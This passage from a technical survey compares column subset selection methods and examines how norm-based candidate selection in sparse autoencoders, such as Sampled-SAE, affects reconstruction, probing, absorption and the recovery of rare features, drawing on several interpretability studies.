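Grigori and Xue tested column-pivoted QR on the pixels of MNIST images rather than a kernel matrix, and it failed in a similar way. Their matrix had 5,000 columns, one per image, and 784 rows, one per pixel. They used the rules to select between 20 and 300 images. Column-pivoted QR was competitive up to about 60 images, then fell behind and ended as the worst method in the comparison. Osinsky's deterministic method had the lowest error throughout. Adaptive randomized pivoting came close to the best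 possible error, and leverage sampling was slightly worse.

Column-pivoted QR did well on Grigori and Xue's other matrices, which included gene measurements and two artificial matrices whose singular values fall quickly. Leverage sampling usually had larger and more variable errors than adaptive randomized pivoting, but the comparison is a little unfair to leverage sampling because they computed its scores from the largest target rank in each experiment. For example, the leverage scores gave equal weight to 300 directions even when the rules kept 20 MNIST images.

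On a very smooth matrix, most of these differences disappear. Epperly and colleagues placed two 100 × 100 grids of points in neighbouring squares and recorded the inverse distance between every point in one and every point in the other. On the resulting 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, column-pivoted QR (run on either the full matrix or a sketch of it), random pivoting and adaptive randomized pivoting all reached similar accuracy.

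How a method recombines the chosen columns can matter more than which columns it chooses. In a 2025 test on the same inverse-distance matrix and a 107 by 22,283 cancer genetics dataset, Epperly chose columns by adaptive randomized pivoting and rebuilt each matrix in several ways. With the best possible weights, the error nearly matched that of random pivoting, the most accurate method in the test. Weights computed only from approximate singular vectors take less computation but gave much larger errors, and on the genetics data the error rose as the method kept more columns. In a feature dictionary, the weights correspond to the decoder.

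### Keeping more columns than dimensions

Once the chosen columns span every dimension of a matrix, extra columns can't lower the projection error, but they can make the reconstruction less sensitive to noise. Epperly and colleagues tested this by reconstructing functions at 8,192 points from measurements at a few of those points, with noise of standard deviation 0.0001. The functions were narrow bumps described by a basis of 500 patterns, so choosing measurement points meant choosing columns of a 500 × 8,192 matrix. Each method needed at least 500 columns.

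Volume sampling was clearly suboptimal. With enough extra points, leverage sampling and leveraged volume sampling both had a lower error than column-pivoted QR. Leveraged volume sampling takes a volume sample of 500 points and adds independent draws by leverage. Leverage sampling was more than ten times as fast as the volume samplers. GappyPOD+E, a deterministic method designed for this task, had the lowest error but took much longer to choose its points.

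The poor result for volume sampling probably comes from its extra points. Kozyrev and Osinsky explain that a volume sample larger than the number of dimensions consists of an ordinary volume sample plus columns drawn uniformly at random. In this experiment the grid ran from −2π to 2π, but the bumps were all centred between 1 and 3. Only 16% of the grid lies in that range, so most of the uniformly drawn points would have measured almost nothing but noise.

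The singular values of this matrix were all equal, so leverage sampling and norm sampling were the same rule here, and both succeeded. A code matrix is unlikely to have equal singular values.

*Leveraged volume sampling for linear regression* (2018) reports a similar pattern on six regression datasets. Plain volume sampling sometimes performed poorly with large samples and leverage sampling performed poorly with small ones, but leveraged volume sampling had neither problem. On the abalone dataset, leverage sampling improved abruptly at a certain sample size, because it takes many independent draws to cover every necessary direction.

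The survey's practical advice depends on how many columns a method may keep:

| Columns kept | Recommended rules |
|---|---|
| Far fewer than the matrix has dimensions | Random pivoting, adaptive randomized pivoting or column-pivoted QR on a sketch; Osinsky's method for the highest accuracy |
| As many as its dimensions, n | Column-pivoted QR or volume sampling |
| Between n and about n log n | Leveraged volume sampling |
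| Many more than n | Leverage sampling |

The last three rows concern least-squares fitting. Sampled-SAE's pre-activations have 768 dimensions, for which n log n is about 5,100. A pool of 60 features belongs in the first row, and a pool of 6,000 is just large enough for the last.

### Deterministic rules against random ones

In October 2026, Kozyrev and Osinsky found a much larger gap between deterministic and random rules. They ran eight deterministic methods, volume sampling and leverage sampling on a table of 21,236 superconducting materials, each described by 82 numbers. The methods kept between 82 and 656 materials, enough to reproduce every column exactly, so the test measured the size of the weights needed to do so, which amplify noise when they are large.

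The deterministic methods were within about 20% of one another. The random rules were about twice as bad when they kept many columns, and ten or more times as bad when they kept close to 82.

An exact formula accounts for much of the gap. For volume sampling, the root-mean-square value of their measure is

√((n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1)),

where m is the number of rows, n the number of columns and k the number kept. For this table it is 145 at k = 82 and 6.1 at k = 656. The formula contains nothing about the data except its size, so volume sampling does no better on an easy matrix than on a hard one. Some of the deterministic methods have the same expression as an upper limit, and on real data they can finish far below it.

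The random rules were not much faster than the fastest deterministic method. Volume sampling and leverage sampling each took slightly longer than one standard factorisation of the matrix, while the deterministic method took about 1.35 times as long as the factorisation when it kept 82 columns.

In a simulation of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixtures separate, each method repeatedly chose 16 indices to cover 16 dimensions. The deterministic methods' errors were between a fifth and a half of volume sampling's. The simulation diverged with leverage sampling, probably because independent draws can repeat an index.

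These tests also show the risk of judging a selection by a proxy. In the Allen–Cahn simulation, the deterministic methods differed by less than 10% on the weight measure but by a factor of two in the final error. In another test, the methods chose where to measure sea temperature from 44,219 ocean points, and some consistently reconstructed later weeks better than others with the same score. Kozyrev and Osinsky advise choosing a method by its results on the quantity the user cares about. For an interpretability researcher, that could be whether particular labelled features are kept.

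### Why the worst case is rare

Even the best choice of 1,000 columns can have an error 1,001 times the best rank-1,000 error. In the 20 kernel tests, the factor for random pivoting was between 1.6 and 10. The error of Grigori and Xue's multi-stage version of adaptive randomized pivoting was even further below its bound. On MNIST, this version chose 300 images in 15 stages of 20. The bound on its expected error is 21¹⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, times the best, but it did slightly better than choosing all the images at once.

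Dereziński, Khanna and Mahoney (2020), in *Improved guarantees and a multiple-descent curve for Column Subset Selection*, use the singular values to explain the gap. They prove better bounds for matrices with favourable spectra, and find that the factor can rise and fall several times as k grows. A lower bound confirms that the peaks are inherent to the problem. They also observed the peaks on real datasets when they varied the width of a kernel, which controls how fast similarity falls with distance.

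The exact formula for the expected error of volume sampling reproduces this behaviour. Suppose a matrix has ten directions with energy 1 and 90 with energy 0.000001. The expected error, as a multiple of the best rank-k error, is:

| Columns kept | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.0 | 11.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The factor peaks at k = 10, just before the energies drop. The best approximation has almost no error there, so even a slight misfit in the chosen columns is very large by comparison. Another steep drop further along would create another peak. Away from the drops, the factor stays close to 1.

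The kernel results fit this account, since the factor for random pivoting was smallest where the singular values fell slowly and largest on COMET_MC_SAMPLE, where they fell fastest. A dictionary with a long tail of rare features probably has slowly falling singular values, so its actual factors are likely to be far below the worst-case ones.

The results also depend on how leverage is distributed across columns. Epperly and colleagues note that when a few columns dominate the strong directions, every sensible method finds them and nearly matches the best possible error, while uniform sampling can fail badly. When no columns stand out, a reasonable choice is easy to find and a better one reduces the error only slightly. *A determinantal point process for column subset selection* (2018) tested this effect on matrices with 20 columns, few enough to check every subset. The DPP behind adaptive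 randomized pivoting did better when the rank-k leverage scores were concentrated in few columns.

### No tests on sparse feature codes

No published experiment appears to run leverage sampling, volume sampling or a DPP on the code matrix of a sparse autoencoder. Results on other matrices may not carry over, because most of those matrices are dense and many are smooth. Codes are non-negative and almost entirely zero, and their column energies can differ by orders of magnitude. The kernel tests remove all differences in norm, so they cannot show what happens when a rule favours large columns.

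Random pivoting beat column-pivoted QR every time on the kernel matrices, but on the four-group dataset column-pivoted QR had less than half the error of random pivoting. Which rule is better for a trained dictionary depends on how much its features overlap and how unequal their energies are.

All of the tests also score a selection as a whole, by its reconstruction error or the size of its weights, and do not count the rare columns it leaves out. Column-pivoted QR scored badly on the kernel matrices because it selected isolated points. In a dictionary, an isolated column may be a rare feature that fires alone, which an auditor might want to keep.

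Oozeer and colleagues cite work on leverage scores and column subset selection in their Sampled-SAE paper, but they did not test leverage scores.

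## Experiments with norm selection in trained sparse autoencoders

The only published tests of norm selection in trained autoencoders appear to be those of Sampled-SAE. Oozeer and colleagues compared Sampled-SAE with BatchTopK and found that limiting the candidate pool by norm made reconstructions worse and training runs less consistent, but improved some measures of how well features match known concepts. They did not count the rare features that each rule keeps.

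### The training setup

The autoencoders used activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each had 65,536 features, with K = 60 and batches of 4,096 tokens. Oozeer and colleagues tried twelve values of l, from 1 to 100.

The amount of training text is unclear. Oozeer and colleagues report training on the first 25 million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of English text, but 50,000 training steps at their batch size would use 205 million tokens. The autoencoders may have seen the same text about eight times. If so, they had only 25 distinct examples from which to learn a feature that fires on one token in a million.

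Most of the measurements come from standard tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced in *SAEBench* (2025). They trained their own autoencoders on 500 million tokens. With dictionaries of about 16,000 features, most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens, but the researchers suggest that larger dictionaries may need more tokens.

### Reconstruction and sparse probing

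The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction error as a share of the variance in the activations, so lower is better. Sparse probing tests whether a few features can identify a known concept, such as a profession or a language. It selects the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on them, and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

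| Measure | BatchTopK | L2 norm, l = 5 | Uniform, l = 4 | Entropy, l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.308 |
| Accuracy with 1 feature | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| Accuracy with 2 features | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.728 |
| Accuracy with 5 features | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
| Accuracy with 10 features | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.829 | 0.818 |

Norm scoring left nearly twice as much variance unexplained as BatchTopK. Its probing accuracy was clearly higher than BatchTopK's with one or five features, almost equal with two, and lower with ten. Nothing in the method explains why the advantage would disappear at two features and return at five, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

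To estimate that noise, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated the same tests on a fixed autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 with one feature, or 0.012 with five, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gains from norm scoring, 0.068 and 0.049, exceed both thresholds. But the thresholds exclude variation between training runs, which can be large. The paper also trained four similar autoencoders from three random seeds each, and a different one scored highest at one-feature probing for each seed.

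The choice of l also favours Sampled-SAE. Oozeer and colleagues seem to have picked the l with the best probing accuracy for each rule, so the table compares the best of up to twelve Sampled-SAE runs with a single BatchTopK result. The one-feature gain is probably too large to come from that choice alone, but only repeated training runs could confirm this.

Even a reliable gain would provide little evidence about rare features, because an autoencoder could lose thousands of them and still do well on the probing tasks. These tasks cover common categories such as news topics and programming languages, and Karvonen and colleagues arranged the data so that at least a fifth of the examples belong to the target class.

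### The "Leverage" results

The table of probing results in the Sampled-SAE paper by Oozeer and colleagues also has rows labelled "Leverage". These rows have the same l, FVU and four accuracies (to four digits) as the L2-norm rows. Selecting by true leverage scores would almost certainly have produced different pools and different results.

The most likely explanation is that "Leverage" was an earlier name for the squared L2 norm, which has no rows in that table. The L2 norm and its square always select the same pool, so two runs with the same random seed could match exactly. Oozeer and colleagues also describe the norm as a fast approximation to leverage scores and leave true leverage scores to future work.

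Elsewhere, the L2 and squared L2 results differ slightly, with automated interpretability scores of 0.868 and 0.864 and similarity scores between training runs of 0.179 and 0.176. These gaps of 0.003 to 0.004 are a rough gauge of noise, but they may understate it because the paired runs could share a seed.

### A baseline that was probably not random

The uniform score was meant to choose the candidate pool at random, but the published feature numbers suggest that it did not. Oozeer and colleagues list ten features from the uniform autoencoder with l = 100, and all ten have numbers below 6,000, the size of the pool. If the pool had been drawn at random from the 65,536 features, the probability of all ten numbers being that low would be about one in 24 billion.

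Uniform scoring gives every feature the same score, so the sorting routine probably broke the ties by taking the lowest-numbered features every time. The baseline would then be an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder with a small fixed dictionary of 6,000 features at l = 100, or 240 at l = 4. Norm scoring, with a slightly larger pool, reconstructed activations much better than the 240-feature version (an FVU of 0.047 against 0.138). That comparison shows an advantage over a small fixed dictionary, but not over random selection.

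### Dense features and absorption

Oozeer and colleagues found that norm scoring could produce two to three times as many dense features (those that fire on more than 10% of tokens) as BatchTopK, and concluded that BatchTopK neglects them.

Much of this increase follows from the size of the pool. If BatchTopK uses its whole budget, the average candidate at l = 5 fires on 20% of tokens under any selection rule, compared with 0.09% for the full dictionary. Dense features are also few under any rule, because with 60 active features per token, at most 600 features (0.9% of the dictionary) can each fire on more than 10% of tokens. Oozeer and colleagues found no evidence that the denser features were more interpretable.

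Norm scoring also reduced feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "snake" because the "snake" feature already includes that information. It is hard to predict where the general feature will fail to activate. SAEBench measures absorption using first letters. It finds the main features for each letter, then calculates how much of the letter's representation comes from other features instead.

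A smaller pool could reduce absorption by itself. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with dictionary size for every architecture they tested, though only slightly for one. At l = 5, only 300 features are eligible in each batch, and a specific feature outside the pool cannot absorb anything. If the pool excludes "snake", the general feature has to fire on that word. Lower absorption may therefore be a side effect of losing rare, specific features. Comparing Sampled-SAE with a BatchTopK autoencoder that has a smaller dictionary would help separate the effect of norm scoring from that of size.

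### Automated interpretability

In SAEBench, as in Cunningham and colleagues' test, a language model describes a feature and then predicts from the description where it will fire. The score is the accuracy of its predictions on 14 texts. Ten of them are random, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 on a feature that rarely fires.

BatchTopK scored highest, at 0.887, followed by the L2 norm at 0.868, the squared L2 norm at 0.864, uniform at 0.839 and entropy at 0.821. The Sampled-SAE scores are for l = 100, while the probing results for norm scoring are for l = 5, so no single Sampled-SAE autoencoder is known to have achieved both sets of results. The 0.019 gap between BatchTopK and the L2 norm barely exceeds the 0.016 limit that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives for this test, and that limit again excludes variation between training runs.

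The same audit found that shuffling an autoencoder's decoder vectors, so that each feature had the wrong direction, left its interpretability and probing scores almost unchanged. Both scores depend only on when features fire, so they cannot show whether a feature's direction is correct.

Norm selection with a large pool may keep some specialised concepts. Among the best-scoring features for the L2 norm, Oozeer and colleagues list ones for the thymus, "btn" in web page code and college education. They describe the norm-selected features as frequent building blocks, but these three look fairly specific. It is hard to say how rare they are without their firing frequencies.

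### Similarity between training runs

Oozeer and colleagues also trained autoencoders from three random seeds and compared their decoder vectors. For each feature in one run, they found the highest cosine similarity with any feature in another run, then averaged over all features. BatchTopK scored 0.277, the L2 norm 0.179, entropy 0.176 and uniform 0.157.

These scores are close to chance. Among 65,536 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given vector has an average cosine of about 0.155. *SynthSAEBench* gives about 0.15 for 16,384 nearly random directions, also in 768 dimensions. The uniform score is almost exactly at chance, as we would expect if most of its dictionary never entered the pool and barely trained. Norm scoring exceeds chance by 0.024 and BatchTopK by 0.122, about five times as much.

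Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report much higher agreement, with a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. Their measure is stricter in one respect, because it pairs each feature with a different partner. They also found that frequently firing features match better across runs, so the low scores for Sampled-SAE may be partly due to a long tail of features that received little training.

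When Oozeer and colleagues compared BatchTopK with Sampled-SAE autoencoders, they found a similarity of about 0.72, far higher than that between two runs of the same method. A shared random seed could explain this. Features that hardly train stay near their starting directions, so two autoencoders that start from the same seed would match on those features even if they had learned nothing in common.

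Oozeer and colleagues nevertheless argue that Sampled-SAE discovers different features. For each scoring rule, they list five features whose best match in the BatchTopK autoencoder had a low similarity, typically below 0.15. But all 20 matches come from the ten BatchTopK features with the highest interpretability scores. The search seems to have covered only those ten features out of 65,536. If so, the low similarities don't show that Sampled-SAE's features are new.

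### The failed synthetic runs

The four-group synthetic dataset could have shown directly which features norm selection loses, but Sampled-SAE explained far less of its variance than BatchTopK did. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, which they were still trying to fix. BatchTopK trained well and explained about 99% of the variance, close to what a perfect model of the features would achieve, because the added noise has 1% of the signal's power.

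They planned to count a true feature as recovered if a learned decoder vector matched it with a similarity of at least 0.7, and to report the recovery rate for each group. They also planned to compare learned firing frequencies with the true ones. They did neither, so nobody knows whether Sampled-SAE recovers frequent, weak features in place of rare, strong ones.

We also can't tell from BatchTopK's 99% how many features it recovered. In the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly.

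No later paper seems to report successful runs. A summary by Oozeer and colleagues on the Thoughtworks website adds no new results.

### One layer of a small model

The reconstruction result is the most likely to hold for other models. Karvonen and colleagues found similar reconstruction trends in Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma 2 2B, but substantially different patterns in probing and absorption. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions and spelling more weakly, so they based their main comparisons on Gemma.

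The experiments also use only one value of K, 60. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing new methods across a range of roughly 20 to 200 active features per token, because many scores change with sparsity. Any advantage norm scoring has at K = 60 might disappear when BatchTopK uses a different K.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would choose candidate pools by norm, by ridge leverage and by random pivoting, give each pool to the same autoencoder, and count how many known rare features it recovers. *SynthSAEBench* provides most of what this test needs. Its 16,384 true features have base firing frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. One of its scores measures how closely learned directions match the true ones, and another measures whether features fire on the right samples.

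To separate rarity from low energy, the experiment should make one change to the standard settings and assign strengths independently of frequency. In the standard settings, average strength falls only from 5 to 4 across the features, so ranking by norm would be almost the same as ranking by frequency. The most frequent features have about 1,250 times the energy of the rarest. A feature that fires on 0.05% of samples needs a strength of about 20 to match the energy of one that fires on 1% at strength 4.5.

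The comparison could then proceed in two stages:

1. **Selection without training.** Apply each rule to the true code matrix and record which features it keeps, grouped by frequency and strength. This measures the losses from selection alone.
2. **Selection during training.** Train autoencoders with K = 25 and pools of 125, 500 and 1,000 features, scoring the activations after ReLU. Count the true features recovered in each group.

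The second stage needs three controls: full BatchTopK, BatchTopK with a dictionary as small as the pool, and a pool drawn at random for each batch. With five seeds per setting, there would be 80 training runs. *SynthSAEBench* reports 15 to 20 minutes per run on one H100 GPU, so training would take at most 27 hours, not counting the time to compute the scores. With batches of 1,024 samples, computing ridge leverage directly would add less computation per batch than three encoder passes, and random pivoting for a pool of 125 would add about a sixth of a pass.

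Full BatchTopK is an essential control because rare features are hard to learn even without a candidate pool. The recommended dictionary for *SynthSAEBench* has 4,096 features, too few to represent every true feature separately. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that training is also slower for features that seldom fire. They changed the learning rule to compensate and detected rare features on *SynthSAEBench* with few misses or false alarms. Their experiments show that researchers can measure recovery of rare features on this benchmark, but the experiments did not compare rules for choosing a candidate pool.

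In theory, ranking by norm and ranking by ridge leverage should give similar results for a rare feature that fires alone, while random pivoting should sometimes select it. The methods should differ more on features that fire together, such as the general and specific features in the benchmark's hierarchies.

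## What trained dictionaries show about norm, frequency and meaning

Keeping the features with the most energy helps interpretability only if high-energy features tend to be meaningful. In trained dictionaries, energy is an unreliable sign of meaning. Several common properties of neural-network activations can give a feature high energy regardless of what it represents. The studies below measured importance, meaning or recurrence between training runs, but none ranked features by column norm, so their implications for norm, leverage and volume rules are inferences.

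### Massive activations and features that cancel

Many language models produce enormous values in a handful of dimensions on a few tokens, often the first in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these massive activations in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

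Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders from several random seeds. They ranked features by importance, measured as the rise in the language model's prediction loss when they set that feature to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run.

| Model | Variance in first component | Recurring, all features | Recurring, top 50 | Recurring, top 50 after exclusion |
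|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 92% |

In the worst cases, the most important features were far less likely to recur than features picked at random. Most of these important features were "tiles", which are each moderately aligned with the first component and together reconstruct it. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. The last column shows the result of removing from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the first component was at least 0.01. This filter excluded less than 4% of live features and required no retraining.

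Tiles can exist because TopK training doesn't penalize large activations. Suppose an autoencoder has to reconstruct a component of strength 1. One feature pointing in exactly that direction can do so with an activation of 1. Two features that point almost entirely sideways, in opposite directions, can produce the same reconstruction if each extends 0.1 along the component. Each needs an activation of 5, and their sideways parts cancel. The pair has an energy of 5² + 5² = 50, compared with 1 for the single feature.

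The two tiles have proportional columns in the code matrix, so a selection rule based on volume treats them as duplicates. Delisle and Tan's formula for the error after deleting one of them shows why that can be dangerous:

| Tiles kept | Squared error, fixed decoder | Squared error, refitted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| One | 25 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Top-norm selection would probably keep both tiles, which wastes a place but does no damage. Volume sampling and random pivoting never keep both, and with a fixed decoder, keeping only one is 25 times as bad as keeping neither. So rules that remove duplicates are safe here only if the decoder can change after selection.

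Cancellation of this kind is common in trained dictionaries. Delisle and Tan took the features most aligned with the first component and measured their contributions in all other directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the energies of the separate contributions added up to 1.9 times the energy of their sum. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratio was 457. For random sets of features, it was slightly below 1. This is the most direct evidence that column energy can greatly overstate what a feature adds to a reconstruction.

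In another experiment, they first applied a mild form of selection by norm, keeping only the 1,500 live features with the largest mean squared activation, and then ranked those by importance. In Pythia-6.9B, this kept about a sixth of the live features, yet only 10% of the top 50 recurred. Many irreproducible features therefore pass a loose cutoff, but it is unknown how many would pass a strict one.

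A feature that fails to recur could still be meaningful. Delisle and Tan also tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After the exclusion, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking. Retraining on activations without the first component gave less uniform results. Automated interpretability scores for the most important features rose in six of eight models and fell in two, and average probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

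Rank-k leverage does not reliably protect against a dominant component, because the effect on leverage scores depends on whether the tiles vary together. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were aligned with the first component. If 63 features always fired in fixed proportions, they would form one strong direction and share a rank-k leverage of 1, or about 0.016 each. A ranking by leverage would probably omit them all. If their activations also varied independently with high energy, they could occupy most of the top 60 directions and score close to 1 each.

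Additive error bounds also become less informative when one direction holds most of the energy. The Qwen autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. In a code matrix with the same concentration of energy, an additive error of 1% of the total energy would be ten times the energy outside the dominant direction.

The problem has simple remedies. Adding a small penalty on activation size in GPT-2 raised recurrence in the top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed reconstruction error and sparsity by less than 1%. The penalty favours features that point straight along the component, because they need the smallest activations. Leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. BatchTopK has no such penalty and showed the same problem as TopK in the affected models, usually in a milder form.

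### A constant offset in the activations

Massive activations appear on particular tokens. Some networks also have dimensions that are large on every token, which gives the activations a large mean μ. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces many dead features, those that never fire, to this offset. Before training, the pre-activation of a feature with encoder vector w is

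w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term is the same for every token. If one dimension always has a value near 1,000, an encoder weight of +0.01 on it adds 10 to every pre-activation, so the feature always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the feature never fires. The ratio of the mean's length to the typical variation around it predicted how many features were dead at the start of training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the number of features that never reached the top K and 0.82 with the number that were always negative.

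The offset distorts norm scores. In the example, the constant term adds 100 per token to the squared norm of both features, while a feature unaffected by the offset might score about 1. Sampled-SAE's equations compute norms before ReLU removes negative values, so the feature that can never fire would tie with the one that always fires, and both would outrank the feature that responds to content. Entropy would also rank both near the maximum. Random pivoting would be less affected, because the constant pattern is a single direction, and projecting it out once removes it from every column.

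Subtracting the mean before training removes the problem for every rule. On ESM3, a protein model, it cut dead features at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. But centring made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the problem is unlikely to explain the Sampled-SAE results on Pythia-160M.

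Centring still left about 58% of features dead after training on Evo1, the DNA model, where four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to have equal variance, left no dead features. Full leverage scores also weight all directions equally, so this result supports the idea behind them, though whitening changed the training data, not how features were chosen.

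### Features that detect the size of an activation

Even without an offset, a standard encoder's output depends on an activation's size as well as its content. The inner product of an activation and an encoder vector is the activation's length multiplied by how well the two directions align. Most modern language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to the next layer, so its length affects the model's output much less than its direction does. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

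They replaced the inner product with the score

‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + bias,

and let training choose the exponent a. A value of 1 gives the usual inner product, and 0 ignores length. On Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features, training settled on 0.26 when all features shared one exponent. When features had their own exponents, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The new score left reconstruction unchanged overall and raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 0.667 to 0.813, averaged over three training runs. Only 8,661 features in the standard dictionary had close counterparts in the new one. The other 55,789 live features in the standard dictionary fired mostly on long activations, with 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. When Naihin and Stambler restricted the probes to the shared features, the accuracy gap shrank to two percentage points. Most of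 the gain therefore came from concepts for which the standard dictionary had no good feature.

The results for the long activations are strange, though. On that quarter of tokens, the standard autoencoder's squared error was 185 times the variance, yet across all tokens it left only 23% of the variance unexplained. Both can be true only if the variance within that quarter is at most about 0.5% of the overall variance, which would be surprising for the tokens with the largest norms. An independently trained autoencoder had a similar error, so a single bad run doesn't explain it. Part of the probing gain may come from comparing against a baseline that reconstructs these tokens unusually badly.

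The advantage was only 3.4 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older form of rescaling. The standard score was better for detecting sentiment, where length may carry information. Automated interpretability was about equal for the two dictionaries, so features that depend on length are not necessarily harder to describe.

Selection by norm squares the effect of a token's length. A token with ten times the usual length counts 100 times as much towards a feature's energy under the inner product, but only 3.3 times as much with an exponent of 0.26. Dividing each token's pre-activations by its length before computing the norms would remove this bias without retraining. It would leave full leverage scores unchanged but could change the other leverage scores and which features volume sampling selects.

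### Frequent, strong and crowded features

Features can also have high energy because they fire often, and here the evidence is more favourable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that many dense features reflect real structure in the model. However, that structure need not be a concept. Delisle and Tan note that the paper identified pairs of dense features with opposite decoder vectors, both aligned with the first principal component. Five of their own ten dictionaries contained one or two features that pointed almost straight along that component, and these recurred in every run. Such a feature is reproducible and important for reconstruction, but an auditor may learn little about the text from it.

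Frequency is a weak guide to which features recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M from three seeds and tested how well statistics from one run predicted recurrence in the others. They scored each statistic by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature and a random unstable one correctly, so 0.5 is chance:

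| Statistic | Score |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Increase in error when the feature is removed, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when the feature fires | 0.780 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| All six statistics they tried | 0.869 |

A feature's strength when active was thus much more informative than its frequency. Energy combines the two, but Lim and colleagues did not test it. Their results don't contradict the finding about massive activations, which concerns the very top of the importance ranking. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence.

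Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, although they had expected isolated features to be more stable. A DPP built from decoder vectors would therefore disfavour the features most likely to be reproducible, because it penalises similarity between the vectors it selects.

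Volume sampling on the code matrix would avoid this fault, because it can keep both a stable feature and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. The two hardly ever fired together, with a median correlation of at most 0.03, so their columns are nearly orthogonal even though their decoder vectors are similar.

### Which concepts get a feature

A selection rule can only keep features that the dictionary has learned. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet acquired features for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the same order from a simple model. Suppose concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and the loss on it is Lᵢ(n) when n features represent it. Training then divides N features among the concepts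 to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

If every concept has the same strength and needs just one feature, the best dictionary covers the N most frequent concepts. If strengths differ, leaving out a concept adds its energy, meaning its frequency times its squared strength, to the loss. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best dictionary would then cover the N concepts with the most energy. Training therefore in effect applies a norm rule before any explicit selection starts.

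Some concepts may need more than one feature. A feature manifold is a concept that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its error by covering the manifold with ever narrower features. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

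N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 10,000 times as large covers only 1,000 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

None of the selection rules would correct this imbalance. Suppose a manifold is present on 20% of tokens at strength 1, and 100 features each cover a separate part of it. Each feature has an energy of 0.002 per token, twice that of an isolated concept that fires at strength 1 on 0.1% of tokens. Ranking by norm would keep all 100 features before the isolated concept. Volume rules would also treat them as distinct, because they fire on different tokens. Their similar decoder vectors would reveal the redundancy, but the code matrix does not contain those vectors. Lim and colleagues found stable, crowded features that look like this,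 although they did not test for manifolds.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds take up many of the features in real dictionaries. When they trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, adding features soon stopped helping. If real manifolds vary in the same way, they would take up few features.

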